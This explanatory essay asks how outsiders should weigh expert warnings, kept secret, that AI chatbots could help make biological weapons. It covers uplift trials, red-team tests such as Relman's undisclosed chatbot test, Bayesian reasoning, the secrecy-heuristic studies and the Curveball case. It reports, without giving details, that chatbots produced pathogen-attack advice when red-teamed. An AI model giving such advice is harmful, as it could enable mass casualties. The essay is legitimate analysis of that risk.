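# How outsiders should weigh expert warnings about AI and biological weapons when the evidence is secret

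## What an outsider can infer when evidence is withheld

A company tests a chatbot, concludes that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and publishes the conclusion without the test results. Readers have to decide how far to believe it. Scientists and government officials put readers in the same position when they describe a danger but withhold the details, sometimes for good reasons. An outsider is anyone who must judge a claim without access to the evidence, even a professor of virology who has not seen the test results. The claimant is the person or organisation making the claim, and secret evidence is evidence that a claimant says exists but does not show the public.

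### What the tests measure and why results stay secret

Developers and governments test AI systems for biological danger in several ways. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with scored answers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Red-teaming is less structured. Testers try to make a system do harmful things, usually before its release. Neither method measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet.

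Measuring uplift requires people, a laboratory and a comparison group. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work alone for eight weeks on tasks that modelled stages of laboratory work with viruses. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling,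 and results from mid-2025 models are a poor guide to later ones.

A model can beat specialists on a written test while novices who use a model gain little in the lab. Someone with either result could truthfully say that AI "could help" people make weapons, and an outsider who has not seen the results cannot tell which kind of evidence supports the claim.

Hong and colleagues published their design and their numbers. Those who make claims without publishing their evidence usually have one of four reasons. The first is an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could cause or enable harm. For example, an attacker could learn what to ask from a list of the dangerous questions that a chatbot answered well. The second is a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement between an outside tester and the company whose model is being tested. The third is government classification,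 which makes disclosure a crime for the people who hold the material. The fourth is commercial interest, since a company may withhold results that would help a rival or make a product look bad.

Commercial pressure can also lead a company to publish less detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, notes that developers write their model reports on aggressive release schedules and often leave out basic facts about method. Some developers have reported scores only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around the safeguards. To show how bad this can get, the paper cites an example from an older industry, in which the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left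 the market.

Much of the evidence an outsider would want does not exist, so secrecy is only part of the problem. In a box on assessing these risks, Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who study whether AI helps with weapons development, or who publish such a study, may inadvertently break national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. This legal risk is greatest for real-world uplift studies, which are the most informative kind. Researchers therefore use "benign proxy tasks", harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, and someone then has to argue that the resemblance is close enough. Governments often classify the relevant data, especially data on how states use AI. Full-scale studies are rare and expensive, and developers report their results in varying detail or not at all. Most of the early published uplift studies found little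 or no effect, often with small samples, but a later one found substantial help. An outsider cannot tell whether the withheld evidence is strong or amounts to one ambiguous pilot study.

### Five sources of evidence about an expert

Plato had Socrates wonder whether a layman could tell a real doctor from a pretender, and Goldman (2001) takes up the same question in *Experts*. He considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field worth relying on. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks those reasons can still have grounds for thinking they are good. He lists five sources of such grounds: the experts' arguments, agreement by other experts, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and other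 credentials), evidence of the experts' interests and biases, and the experts' track records.

Secrecy does the most damage to what outsiders can learn from experts' arguments. A listener can learn from an argument directly, by seeing that its premises are true and support its conclusion. Novices can seldom do this even when the evidence is public, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people with the right expertise can check them. A listener can also learn indirectly, by watching a debate and inferring that an expert who answers every objection knows more than one who leaves objections unanswered. When the evidence is secret, even specialists cannot check the argument directly unless they have access. The debate also becomes a poor guide to who knows more, because critics cannot rebut results they have not seen, and the claimant can always reply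 that they would think differently if they had.

Agreement by other experts also loses much of its weight when the evidence is secret, because a second opinion adds support only if the second expert could have noticed the first one's mistake.

Outsiders can still make some use of third-party appraisal. They can see a claimant's degrees and posts, but these are evidence of general competence and don't show whether this particular test was any good, which a peer reviewer would have examined. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer omit the hazardous details from its public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Outsiders would still have to take someone's word, but it would be the word of a second party that has read the material.

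An expert's interests are usually easier to find out about than secret evidence. Employers, investments and grants are often on the public record when test results are not, although a confidentiality agreement can hide the financial tie along with the findings. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs in which conclusions varied with funding: 38% of studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company funding. That gap doesn't require anyone to have lied, since companies may also choose to fund the studies most likely to come out well.

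Goldman thinks track record may be the best of the five sources, because a statement that only experts can check today may later become checkable by anyone. His example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, which an ordinary person can't confirm now but could confirm on the day by looking up. Warnings about AI and biological weapons rarely become checkable in this way. Most say that something could happen and give no date, and a year without an attack is consistent with a mistaken warning, safeguards that worked, or luck. Some people who give these warnings have also made more definite predictions that outsiders can score, but a good record on those helps only if it carries over to a different question.

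Goldman briefly compares his novice to a juror who hears conflicting eyewitnesses, and this comparison fits secret evidence better than his main case does. The juror cannot watch the crime, but he can find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. Similarly, an outsider can often ask whether the person making a claim ran the test, read the results, or heard about them from a colleague, and whether that person has the training to understand what they saw.

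### Whether novices can use the criteria at all

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, argues that novices cannot use these criteria as their inventor hoped. He thinks the criteria do pick out reliable experts, but applying them well takes the expertise that novices lack. A practised debater will outshine a real expert who debates badly. To judge whether agreement among scientists means anything, a novice must know whether they defer to each other too much, and the right amount of deference differs from field to field. Climate scientists accuse sceptics of taking industry money and are accused in turn of chasing grants, and deciding whose incentives distort more requires knowing a lot about how research works. Lasting disputes have people with excellent credentials on both sides. Experts even disagree about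 what counted as a success, as they did over the effects of the COVID lockdowns.

Levy holds that novices who adjudicate between experts are doing something as unreliable as "epistemic trespassing", the philosophical term for an expert in one field passing judgement in another. On his account, people who apply the criteria for judging experts are really extending trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university, for example, comes to trust its professors. If the original trust was misplaced, even careful use of the criteria will repeat the mistake.

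The trial by Hong and colleagues is a convenient test of how much of this applies to a secret warning about biology, because its results are public and a reader can see where expertise becomes necessary. A reader who knows no biology can establish that there was a comparison group, that the researchers registered their main measure in advance, and that only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. But judging whether undergraduates doing harmless work for eight weeks are a fair model of a determined attacker requires knowledge of laboratories and of attackers. A novice who answers that question with confidence is trespassing in Levy's sense.

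When the evidence is secret, outsiders can answer fewer questions from public information, but they can still answer some without training in virology. These include whether the claimant took part in the test, whether the test compared using AI with using the internet or with using neither, and whether the claimant sells the product or a remedy for the danger.

The objection also draws on long public disputes, especially over climate and vaccines, in which capable people work hard to imitate the signs of reliability. Levy reasons that if a simple check could settle such a dispute, people would already have used it and the dispute would be over. That seems right about old disputes, but a new warning from a single claimant has not yet been tested this way, so a simple check may still catch a bad one. Levy concedes something similar when he says that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony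 and that reminding people to look at credentials or financial interests sometimes helps.

Levy's argument is harder to answer when it comes to how much a fact about the claimant should change an outsider's belief. The outsider can often tell the direction of the change but has only a rough idea of its size, and that idea rests partly on trust in newspapers, universities and governments that the outsider has never tested. Levy's remedy is to build institutions that make the visible signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability, as trade associations once did for buyers who no longer knew their sellers. An independent body that reads the hazardous details and vouches for them would be one such institution.

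### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should move a belief, and Goldman uses it in his own analysis of testimony. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the testimony = odds before the testimony × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the warning if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose an outsider gives a claim a 10% chance before hearing any warning, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the expert would issue this warning with 90% probability if the claim were true and 30% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the initial odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%.

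Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 claims of this kind, 100 are true and lead to 90 warnings, and 900 are false and lead to 270. Of the 360 warnings, 90 are correct, which is one in four. The source warns of 90% of real dangers, but its warnings are still more likely to be wrong than right because false claims outnumber true ones nine to one.

Most of the effort in judging secret evidence goes into estimating the second figure, the 30%. This is the chance that a warning would appear even if the claim were false. Outsiders tend to count only the chance of a lie, but the figure also includes honest errors, such as using a poor comparison group or mistaking a fluent answer for a correct one. If the figure were 60%, the ratio would drop to 1.5 and belief would rise only to about 14%. If it were 3%, the ratio would be 30 and belief would reach about 77%. The figure is higher when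 the source has a stake in being believed. Agreement from a second source raises the overall ratio only to the extent that the two sources would not make the same error.

The starting probability matters as much. With the same ratio of 3, someone who starts at 1% ends at about 3%, and someone who starts at 50% ends at 75%. Two readers can therefore agree on how reliable a claimant is and still disagree widely about the claim. They may also have different claims in mind. "AI answers specialist questions correctly" deserves a much higher starting probability than "AI lets novices succeed where they would otherwise fail", and a vaguely worded warning can lead readers to treat evidence for the first as evidence for the second. The right response also depends on how severe the danger is, so even a 25% chance of a grave one may justify expensive precautions.

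Secrecy supports a claim only if claimants withhold evidence more often when the claim is true than when it is false. The danger of publishing hazardous information gives some reason to expect this, because alarming results are more dangerous to publish than reassuring ones. But a claimant with weak results can cite this danger just as easily. Contracts and classification tend to keep both kinds of results secret, so secrecy for those reasons is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Commercial secrecy could count for or against the claim, depending on which result would hurt sales.

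Complete silence about method probably counts against a claim. The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues includes the number of test items, the scoring method, the exact model version, the human baseline and the statistical uncertainty. A claimant with sound results can usually publish most of these details without helping an attacker, so the details are somewhat more likely to be missing when the results are poor.

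### How people respond to secrecy

In experiments, people have trusted information labelled secret more than this reasoning justifies. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested whether Americans take secrecy as a sign of quality in foreign policy. Details of the first two experiments come from *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press account reposted on a discussion forum. In the first, 97 people recruited online played State Department advisers and decided whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. They read one favourable and one unfavourable item about each. Some were told that the unfavourable item had been classified and the favourable one public, and the rest were told the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, average support was 2.53 when the unfavourable item had been classified and 3.01 when the favourable one had.

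In the second experiment, 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council. Only one had a stamp showing it had once been secret. Students who believed the Council's paper had been secret rated its quality 8 out of 11 on average, while those who believed it had always been public rated it 6.89. The overall gap appears smaller. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, reports mean quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information.

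The third experiment comes closest to the outsider's situation. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (2013) quotes the researchers' description, in which people read a real 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan and learned that the National Security Council had based decisions on it. Those who thought the memo had been secret found it more accurate and useful, and judged the Council's actions wiser. Someone who hears that a company or a ministry has acted on secret evidence about AI may be tempted to judge the decision wiser for the same reason, with less to go on, since the people in the experiment had read the memo.

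The samples were small, and the participants may have been less foolish than they appear from the numbers. Nicholas Bohm, a commenter on *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, pointed out that officials keep minutes secret so that people will speak frankly, so a paper never meant for the public may be more candid. According to Richey's summary, the researchers also accept that secret information is sometimes better. Neither point helps much with a public warning about AI, because the claimant wrote the warning for an audience, and outsiders can't see the secret results, however candid they may be.

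If audiences give secret material extra credit, officials also have a motive to keep more of it secret, as *Our Secret Bias*, a blog commentary on the research, observes. Partial disclosure may have a similar effect. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), a study using two nationally representative survey experiments, argues that hints from unnamed officials about secret policy can raise support for military force because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

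Visible redactions can make readers more likely to believe in a conspiracy. In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021) tested this on 2,524 people using the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which investigators blamed on a fuel-tank explosion and conspiracy theorists blame on a navy missile. One group read official documents supporting the investigators. Another read the same text with black boxes added over blank space to look like redactions. A control group read recipes. On a scale from 1 to 6, average belief in a conspiracy was 2.60 among the recipe readers, 2.32 among those who read the clean documents and 2.52 among those who saw the boxes, so the fake redactions erased most of the documents' effect. A second experiment again found more conspiracy belief among people who saw the boxes. The researchers had expected the effect to be stronger in people already drawn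 to conspiracy theories, but it wasn't in either experiment.

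## A Stanford scientist's account of a chatbot test he cannot disclose

In the summer of 2025, an AI company hired David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. Its answers described how someone could alter a dangerous pathogen and attack the public with it. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a New York Times investigation from April 2026, opens with his account. Relman would not name the chatbot because he had a confidentiality agreement with its maker. He also asked the newspaper to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He said the company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

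Because of the contract, outsiders cannot find out whether the company released the model, compare Relman's account with the company's published test results, or try similar questions on the finished product. Other microbiologists also cannot judge whether the model's answers were right, because of the information hazard.

AI companies have brought in outside weapons experts to test their models since at least GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), OpenAI gave early versions of the model to specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It then described the tests in an unusually explicit system card, a developer's report on how a model was tested. Readers had to trust OpenAI's account of much of the testing, but they knew which model the experts had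 tested.

### Observation, accuracy and real-world danger

Relman's testimony contains three claims that are easy to mistake for one. The first is that the chatbot produced this text. The second is that the text was correct and contained something that was not already easy to find. The third is that someone planning an attack would get further with the chatbot than without it. A witness can be an excellent judge of one of these claims and no better than anyone else at judging another.

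Relman's observation of what the chatbot wrote has the best support. He was at the keyboard and needed no special training to read what was on the screen, so he would have to be lying or badly misremembering for it to be false. He has a reputation to lose, and the company presumably has a log of the conversation that would show whether he made it up. The company's public silence is weak evidence either way, because it would have to identify itself to contradict him.

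Relman's financial tie to the company doesn't make a false report more likely. A tester who wants more work has a reason to keep quiet or praise the company's safeguards, and Relman did neither. People who work on biosecurity do gain attention, and sometimes funding, when the public takes the danger seriously, but inventing a transcript would be a reckless way to get either.

There is some doubt about exactly what the chatbot wrote, because Relman gave the newspaper a summary months after the event. When he spoke of the chatbot's "deviousness and cunning", he was interpreting the text as well as reporting it. An outsider can be nearly certain that the chatbot's output alarmed Relman, but a little less certain that it would alarm another expert as much.

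His training matters a great deal for judging the chatbot's accuracy. *David Relman, MD*, a profile from CISAC, the Stanford security centre where he was once science co-director, credits him with developing molecular methods for identifying new pathogens. He was vice-chair of the National Academy of Sciences committee that reviewed the science in the FBI's investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, and he served on the US government's advisory board on biosecurity. Someone with that background would notice many of the mistakes a fluent chatbot makes in microbiology and would be hard to impress with textbook material.

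Even so, his word is only partial evidence that the answers were accurate. He read them but did not try them out (no responsible scientist would), and laboratory procedures that look sound on paper often fail. Some of what he read was about carrying out an attack, which microbiology does little to help him judge, although his years of advising the government may help. The Times did not report that a second specialist heard the biological details in confidence. Such a check could have caught a mistake without making the details public, if his contract allowed it.

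It is even harder to judge whether the material was new. Relman said that the chatbot answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, which counts against the suspicion that it only repeated a plan he had given it. But an idea that is new to a microbiologist may be familiar to people who study terrorism. OpenAI's expectations that summer were more modest. In June, Fortune (2025) quoted Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety work, as saying that the worry was people replicating threats that experts already knew well, and that wholly new ones had not arrived. Heidecke was speaking about OpenAI's models, and Relman may have tested another company's.

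Relman's testimony gives the least support to the claim of real-world danger, however honest or expert he is. That claim is about uplift, so establishing it requires comparing what people can do with the chatbot and without it. Relman's conversation shows only what the chatbot produced, and nobody tried to get the same plan from a search engine. *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* describes a study that included such a comparison. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people with at least one university biology course, then randomly assigned them to a group with access to the model or a control group with only the internet.

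That study measured access to information, which is not enough to make a weapon. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested something closer to making one, but did not show a clear benefit for novices. Relman knew what to ask and could tell a good answer from a bad one, so his experience is better evidence of what the chatbot could offer a skilled microbiologist than of what it could offer a novice.

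Nobody else has good evidence about attackers either. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from early 2026, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University counts fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. She says that with so few cases, it is hard to know whether a lack of knowledge is what stops people. The same article quotes Anthropic admitting that it has a limited understanding of who the attackers might be and what they would need, partly because governments restrict the information. The question was still open in September 2026. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), reprinted from the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina's newsletter, lists among the unknowns how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time. Jetelina notes that AI helps mainly with knowledge.

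Each of the three claims more or less depends on the one before, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the chatbot produced the text, and thinks there is a 60% chance that such a text was correct and new and a 30% chance that a correct and new text would help a real attacker. The chance that all three claims hold is then 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 17%. Another reader who accepts the first two figures but puts the last at 70% would get about 40%. These numbers are only illustrations. The two readers believe Relman equally but disagree about how likely a correct and new text is to help an attacker, and he has no evidence that could settle that.

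### The transcripts that other experts read

Unlike Relman, other scientists who had probed chatbots for dangerous answers shared more than a dozen conversations with the newspaper, including some with models that anyone could use. The best known, Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supplied conversations with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude but kept back others that he considered too dangerous to share. A scientist in the Midwest, who asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisal, described a long answer from a Google research tool. He said it was not entirely accurate but could still have helped someone with bad intentions a good deal. If he is right, an inaccurate answer can still add to the danger, so the claim that an answer is dangerous depends less on the claim that it is accurate than the multiplication implies.

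The New York Times then showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed ways of spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in a high-security laboratory, thought the chats with logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. He said making a virus is not necessarily the main difficulty for experienced attackers, but turning it into a weapon is a major one. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together, but he did worry about experienced people using AI.

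These remarks are less conclusive than they first appear, because the article does not report how many of the seven found the chats accurate, how the paper chose them, or whether each of them read every transcript. Hanke's "realistic" comes closest to a judgement of accuracy, but it covers only some of the proposals. Kuhn and Palacios both said the real-world risk lay with people who already have skills, which agrees with what most of the biosecurity experts told Transformer. Few people have both the training and the wish to kill, so the danger is narrower than a headline about chatbots and biological weapons suggests.

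Kuhn's point also makes the laboratory trial less reassuring than many people take it to be. If skilled attackers struggle mainly with the stages after the laboratory, tests of novices at the bench do not measure the help that would matter most to those attackers. Jasper Götting, who studies these risks at the non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of such weapons less well than the laboratory side. The chatbot Relman tested gave advice on both. Outsiders should therefore be slow to dismiss his warning on the grounds that novices did poorly in a laboratory, though nobody has shown that such advice works.

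Esvelt has interests that could bias him in more than one direction. He has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He has also warned about synthetic biology for years, and he wants companies to restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users, a policy that alarming transcripts help to justify. In 2023 he helped prepare a demonstration for a White House meeting. After ChatGPT gave him instructions, he packed the unassembled ingredients of a pathogen into test tubes, and a colleague carried them in. The demonstration went further than text, but Esvelt is an expert, and he stopped before the assembly that Palacios thinks an amateur could not manage. For the transcripts, at least, his opinions matter less than Relman's, because other people could read the same text and disagree with him.

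### What the companies replied

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all told the newspaper that the chats it had seen did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, disagreed with Esvelt's claim that a biologist could fairly easily turn one of Claude's answers to harmful use. She distinguished between producing plausible text and giving people what they would need to act. An OpenAI spokesperson said one ChatGPT example did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to do real harm. Google's spokesperson said the company's biologists had reviewed the Gemini chats Esvelt supplied and found the information public and harmless.

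In the replies the paper printed, no company denied that its chatbot had produced the text. The companies disputed whether the information was new and whether it was dangerous, and a transcript alone cannot settle either question. Their argument has some merit, because a list of facts from published papers can look terrifying yet add little to what a determined reader could find. Still, collecting scattered facts helps someone who would not have found them.

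The companies are also defending products. They know more than outsiders about their own tests, but they have an obvious reason to describe a bad answer as harmless. Google's spokesperson also said that its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" of the questions. That is a little awkward for Google but not quite a contradiction, since a careful company may block a question whose answer is probably harmless. Sanderford said Anthropic does this, accepting that Claude will refuse some innocent requests. Anthropic also describes the stronger protections it switched on for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that biology is the area of AI risk that worries him most. A company can consistently hold that the technology is becoming dangerous and that these particular chats were not, but both claims serve its interests, and an outsider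 can't check the second without expert help.

The newspaper also has an interest, because it is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI denies the claim, and the article discloses the suit. The suit is hardly a reason to doubt the words the reporters quoted, though it might have led them to choose the most damaging examples and leave others out. But the article is as hard on Google and Anthropic as on OpenAI. It also reports that most experts think a major biological catastrophe remains unlikely, and that dozens of them think AI has meaningfully raised the risk.

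### From the shared transcripts to Relman's

The article doesn't report that the seven experts, or anyone else outside the company, read Relman's conversation. The experts assessed other people's evidence, though a reader could easily finish the article thinking they had backed Relman. The companies' replies don't cover his conversation either, since they concern the chats that the newspaper shared with them.

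The shared transcripts indirectly support his account. They show that several companies' chatbots, some already on sale, have produced text of the general kind he described, which makes his account more plausible. Reporters themselves also asked ChatGPT and Claude some sensitive questions and got detailed answers. Nobody can repeat Relman's test that way without knowing which product he used.

The shared conversations help less with accuracy, because they differ from Relman's in too many respects. Relman tested an unreleased model, perhaps with weaker safeguards than the public version. He asked different questions, about a pathogen that may not appear in any of the other chats. Scientists also chose the shared conversations from exchanges that worried them and held back the worst, so Relman's could be more dangerous than anything the seven experts read. It could also be less dangerous, if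 a long evening alone with the material made it seem worse than it was.

The newspaper also heard from a selected group of testers, those with something alarming to report. A tester who spent a week with a chatbot and got nothing useful would have had little reason to call a journalist, and perhaps no contractual right to. Other tests gave a milder picture. Transformer describes exercises in which Google and Anthropic asked experts to coax newer models into helping with biological threats. The models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery and missing detail. They also showed poor strategic judgement, whereas Relman described "cunning". The models were different and the companies chose what to publish, so neither account refutes the other, but a reader who knows only Relman's account has seen the more frightening end of the range.

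The experts and companies who could read the shared transcripts still disagreed about the real-world danger. There is no reason to think Relman's would have led them to agree.

### Repetition and partial confirmation

Later accounts of the investigation often sound more certain than the original. Futurism wrote that a chatbot had given Relman "viable" instructions, a judgement the Times never printed. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an incident database entry labelled as AI-generated, states that researchers "found" chatbots giving scientists detailed instructions for making and deploying such weapons. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), an August commentary for a network that studies extremism, treats the Times report as having shown that chatbots produce strikingly detailed suggestions, and bases an argument about toxin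 attacks on it. All three accounts rest on the same article and would exist in much the same form if Relman had been wrong about the biology. Reading them should therefore not change anyone's estimate of whether he was right, even though together they may seem like mounting evidence.

OpenAI provides better support for the accuracy claim, but that support may not be independent of Relman's account. In July 2025, the summer of Relman's test, Fortune (2025) quoted the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak on a new product, ChatGPT Agent. Citing the company's tests and outside experts, Barak said that a version without safeguards could narrow the gap in knowledge and give advice closer to a specialist's. Relman may have been one of those experts, in which case Barak was partly passing on what Relman had told the company. The confidentiality agreement that keeps the product secret also prevents outsiders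 from knowing whether the two accounts are independent.

A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people, apparently ordinary users, had asked ChatGPT about such weapons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), an article on the technology site Gizmodo. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. Their review adds evidence about accuracy, on which Relman's account alone is incomplete, and it covered conversations he had no part in. But the finding comes second-hand from people the Journal did not name, with no figure for how many exchanges the experts judged accurate. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful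 biological information.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, also drawing on the Journal's report, adds that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn. Employees said even high-school biology students could follow some of the answers. Understanding a written answer is much easier than carrying it out, and Pearl thinks a reliable book is probably still more dangerous than a chatbot. OpenAI banned the users without notifying the authorities, and neither account mentions anyone who tried to act on what they read.

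## Iraq's mobile germ laboratories and the grading of secret sources

Intelligence agencies can also mistake repetition for confirmation, even with far better access than a newspaper reader has. Six weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, Secretary of State Colin Powell (2003) told the UN Security Council that Iraq was making biological weapons in factories hidden on trucks and railway wagons. His main witness was an Iraqi chemical engineer who, Powell said, had supervised one of the factories, watched it run, and been there in 1998 when an accident killed twelve technicians. Powell said three other sources supported the story: a civil engineer, someone "in a position to know", and a major who had defected. He said Iraq had at least seven of these factories, on perhaps 18 trucks.

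Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no sign of the mobile germ factories. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong. According to the Arms Control Association, it told him that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The commission's *Case Study*, published in 2005, traces the claim about the factories almost entirely to a chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had made the story up. Outsiders can compare this public warning with the secret files behind it, which they rarely get to do.

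### An informant whom the CIA could not question

Curveball was seeking asylum abroad when he began talking to a foreign intelligence service. The commission did not name the service, but Drogin and Goetz, in a Los Angeles Times investigation, identify it as Germany's BND. The Germans questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let American officers question him, saying he would refuse to speak to Americans.

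The DIA officers who circulated the reports did not try to find out whether the source was honest. One told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that analysts were responsible for validating sources. The CIA's weapons analysts checked the story only for consistency, technical plausibility and fit with what they already knew. They could not check whether he had ever worked where he said he had. After the war, investigators found that he had been fired in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began, and travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident.

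Analysts could not get those records before the invasion, but they could get satellite images. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that a wall blocked the route Curveball said the trailers used at one site. Analysts set this aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool satellites. They also took years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the factories were well hidden. If the analysts would have counted a search in favour of the factories whether or not it found anything, its result was not evidence that the factories existed.

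Iraq had concealed a biological weapons programme until 1995, and US agencies had badly underestimated it. The commission accepted that the analysts' suspicion was reasonable and found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements. It criticised them for letting suspicion become presumption and then accepting a weak source because he agreed with it.

### The doubts that never reached Powell

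One American met Curveball before the war, a Pentagon officer on loan to the CIA who saw him in May 2000 for a medical evaluation. The evaluation was meant to show whether he had been exposed to a biological agent, but it was inconclusive. The officer noticed that Curveball seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had given his lack of English as a reason a meeting was impossible. In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that much of his reporting was probably true but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

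The bluntest warning came that autumn, when a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be inventing his story. The representative said the service would deny all this in public to avoid embarrassment. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence and did not know how much depended on Curveball.

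At a heated meeting on 19 December 2002, one of the division chief's subordinates argued that nobody had vetted Curveball. She pointed out that his information had improved over time and then dried up once he had secured residency. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The analyst seems to have won. The official who called the meeting wrote a summary that played down the doubts and listed five reasons to trust Curveball, one of which was that American contractors had replicated his design and found that it worked. Even a working copy would have shown only that such a factory was possible, and *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg looked into the claim and concluded that the contractors had built nothing and only drawings existed.

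Accounts of the last few days before the speech conflict. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and then its director, George Tenet, on the night before the speech. Both men deny it. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone told Powell, who had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful material. Listeners who believed the claim because Powell was sincere would still have been misled about the factories.

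The story may also have grown as it passed from one agency to another. Five senior German officials told Drogin and Goetz that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them, and that they had told the Americans this. If that is true, he was never the eyewitness Powell described. But these officials had a reason to blame Washington, since their own service had officially stood by his reports. The commission also contradicted them, reporting that he claimed to have been present at a production run.

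### One source that looked like several

Intelligence officers call information circular reporting when it comes from a single source but reaches the reader by several routes, so that it seems to confirm itself. In Curveball's case, the most obvious form was the number of reports. The commission observed that a steady stream of reports in the president's daily briefing makes the information seem confirmed even when every report comes from the same person. Several foreign services had also judged Curveball credible, but at least one of them had been reading the same reports, and none had been able to verify them.

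After the invasion, troops found two trailers that the CIA presented as probable mobile weapons plants. When shown photographs of them, Curveball picked out components that he said resembled those he had described. Using his identification to support the CIA's reading of the trailers was circular, because the trailers were supposed to corroborate his story. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

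Powell's other three sources had each supplied a single report on the subject. One, apparently the civil engineer, retracted his statement in October 2003. Another, apparently the major, had come to the DIA through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, so analysts began using it again within months. A DIA official who knew about the warning attended two meetings to prepare Powell's speech but did not realise that the material came from this man. The commission published very little about the remaining source.

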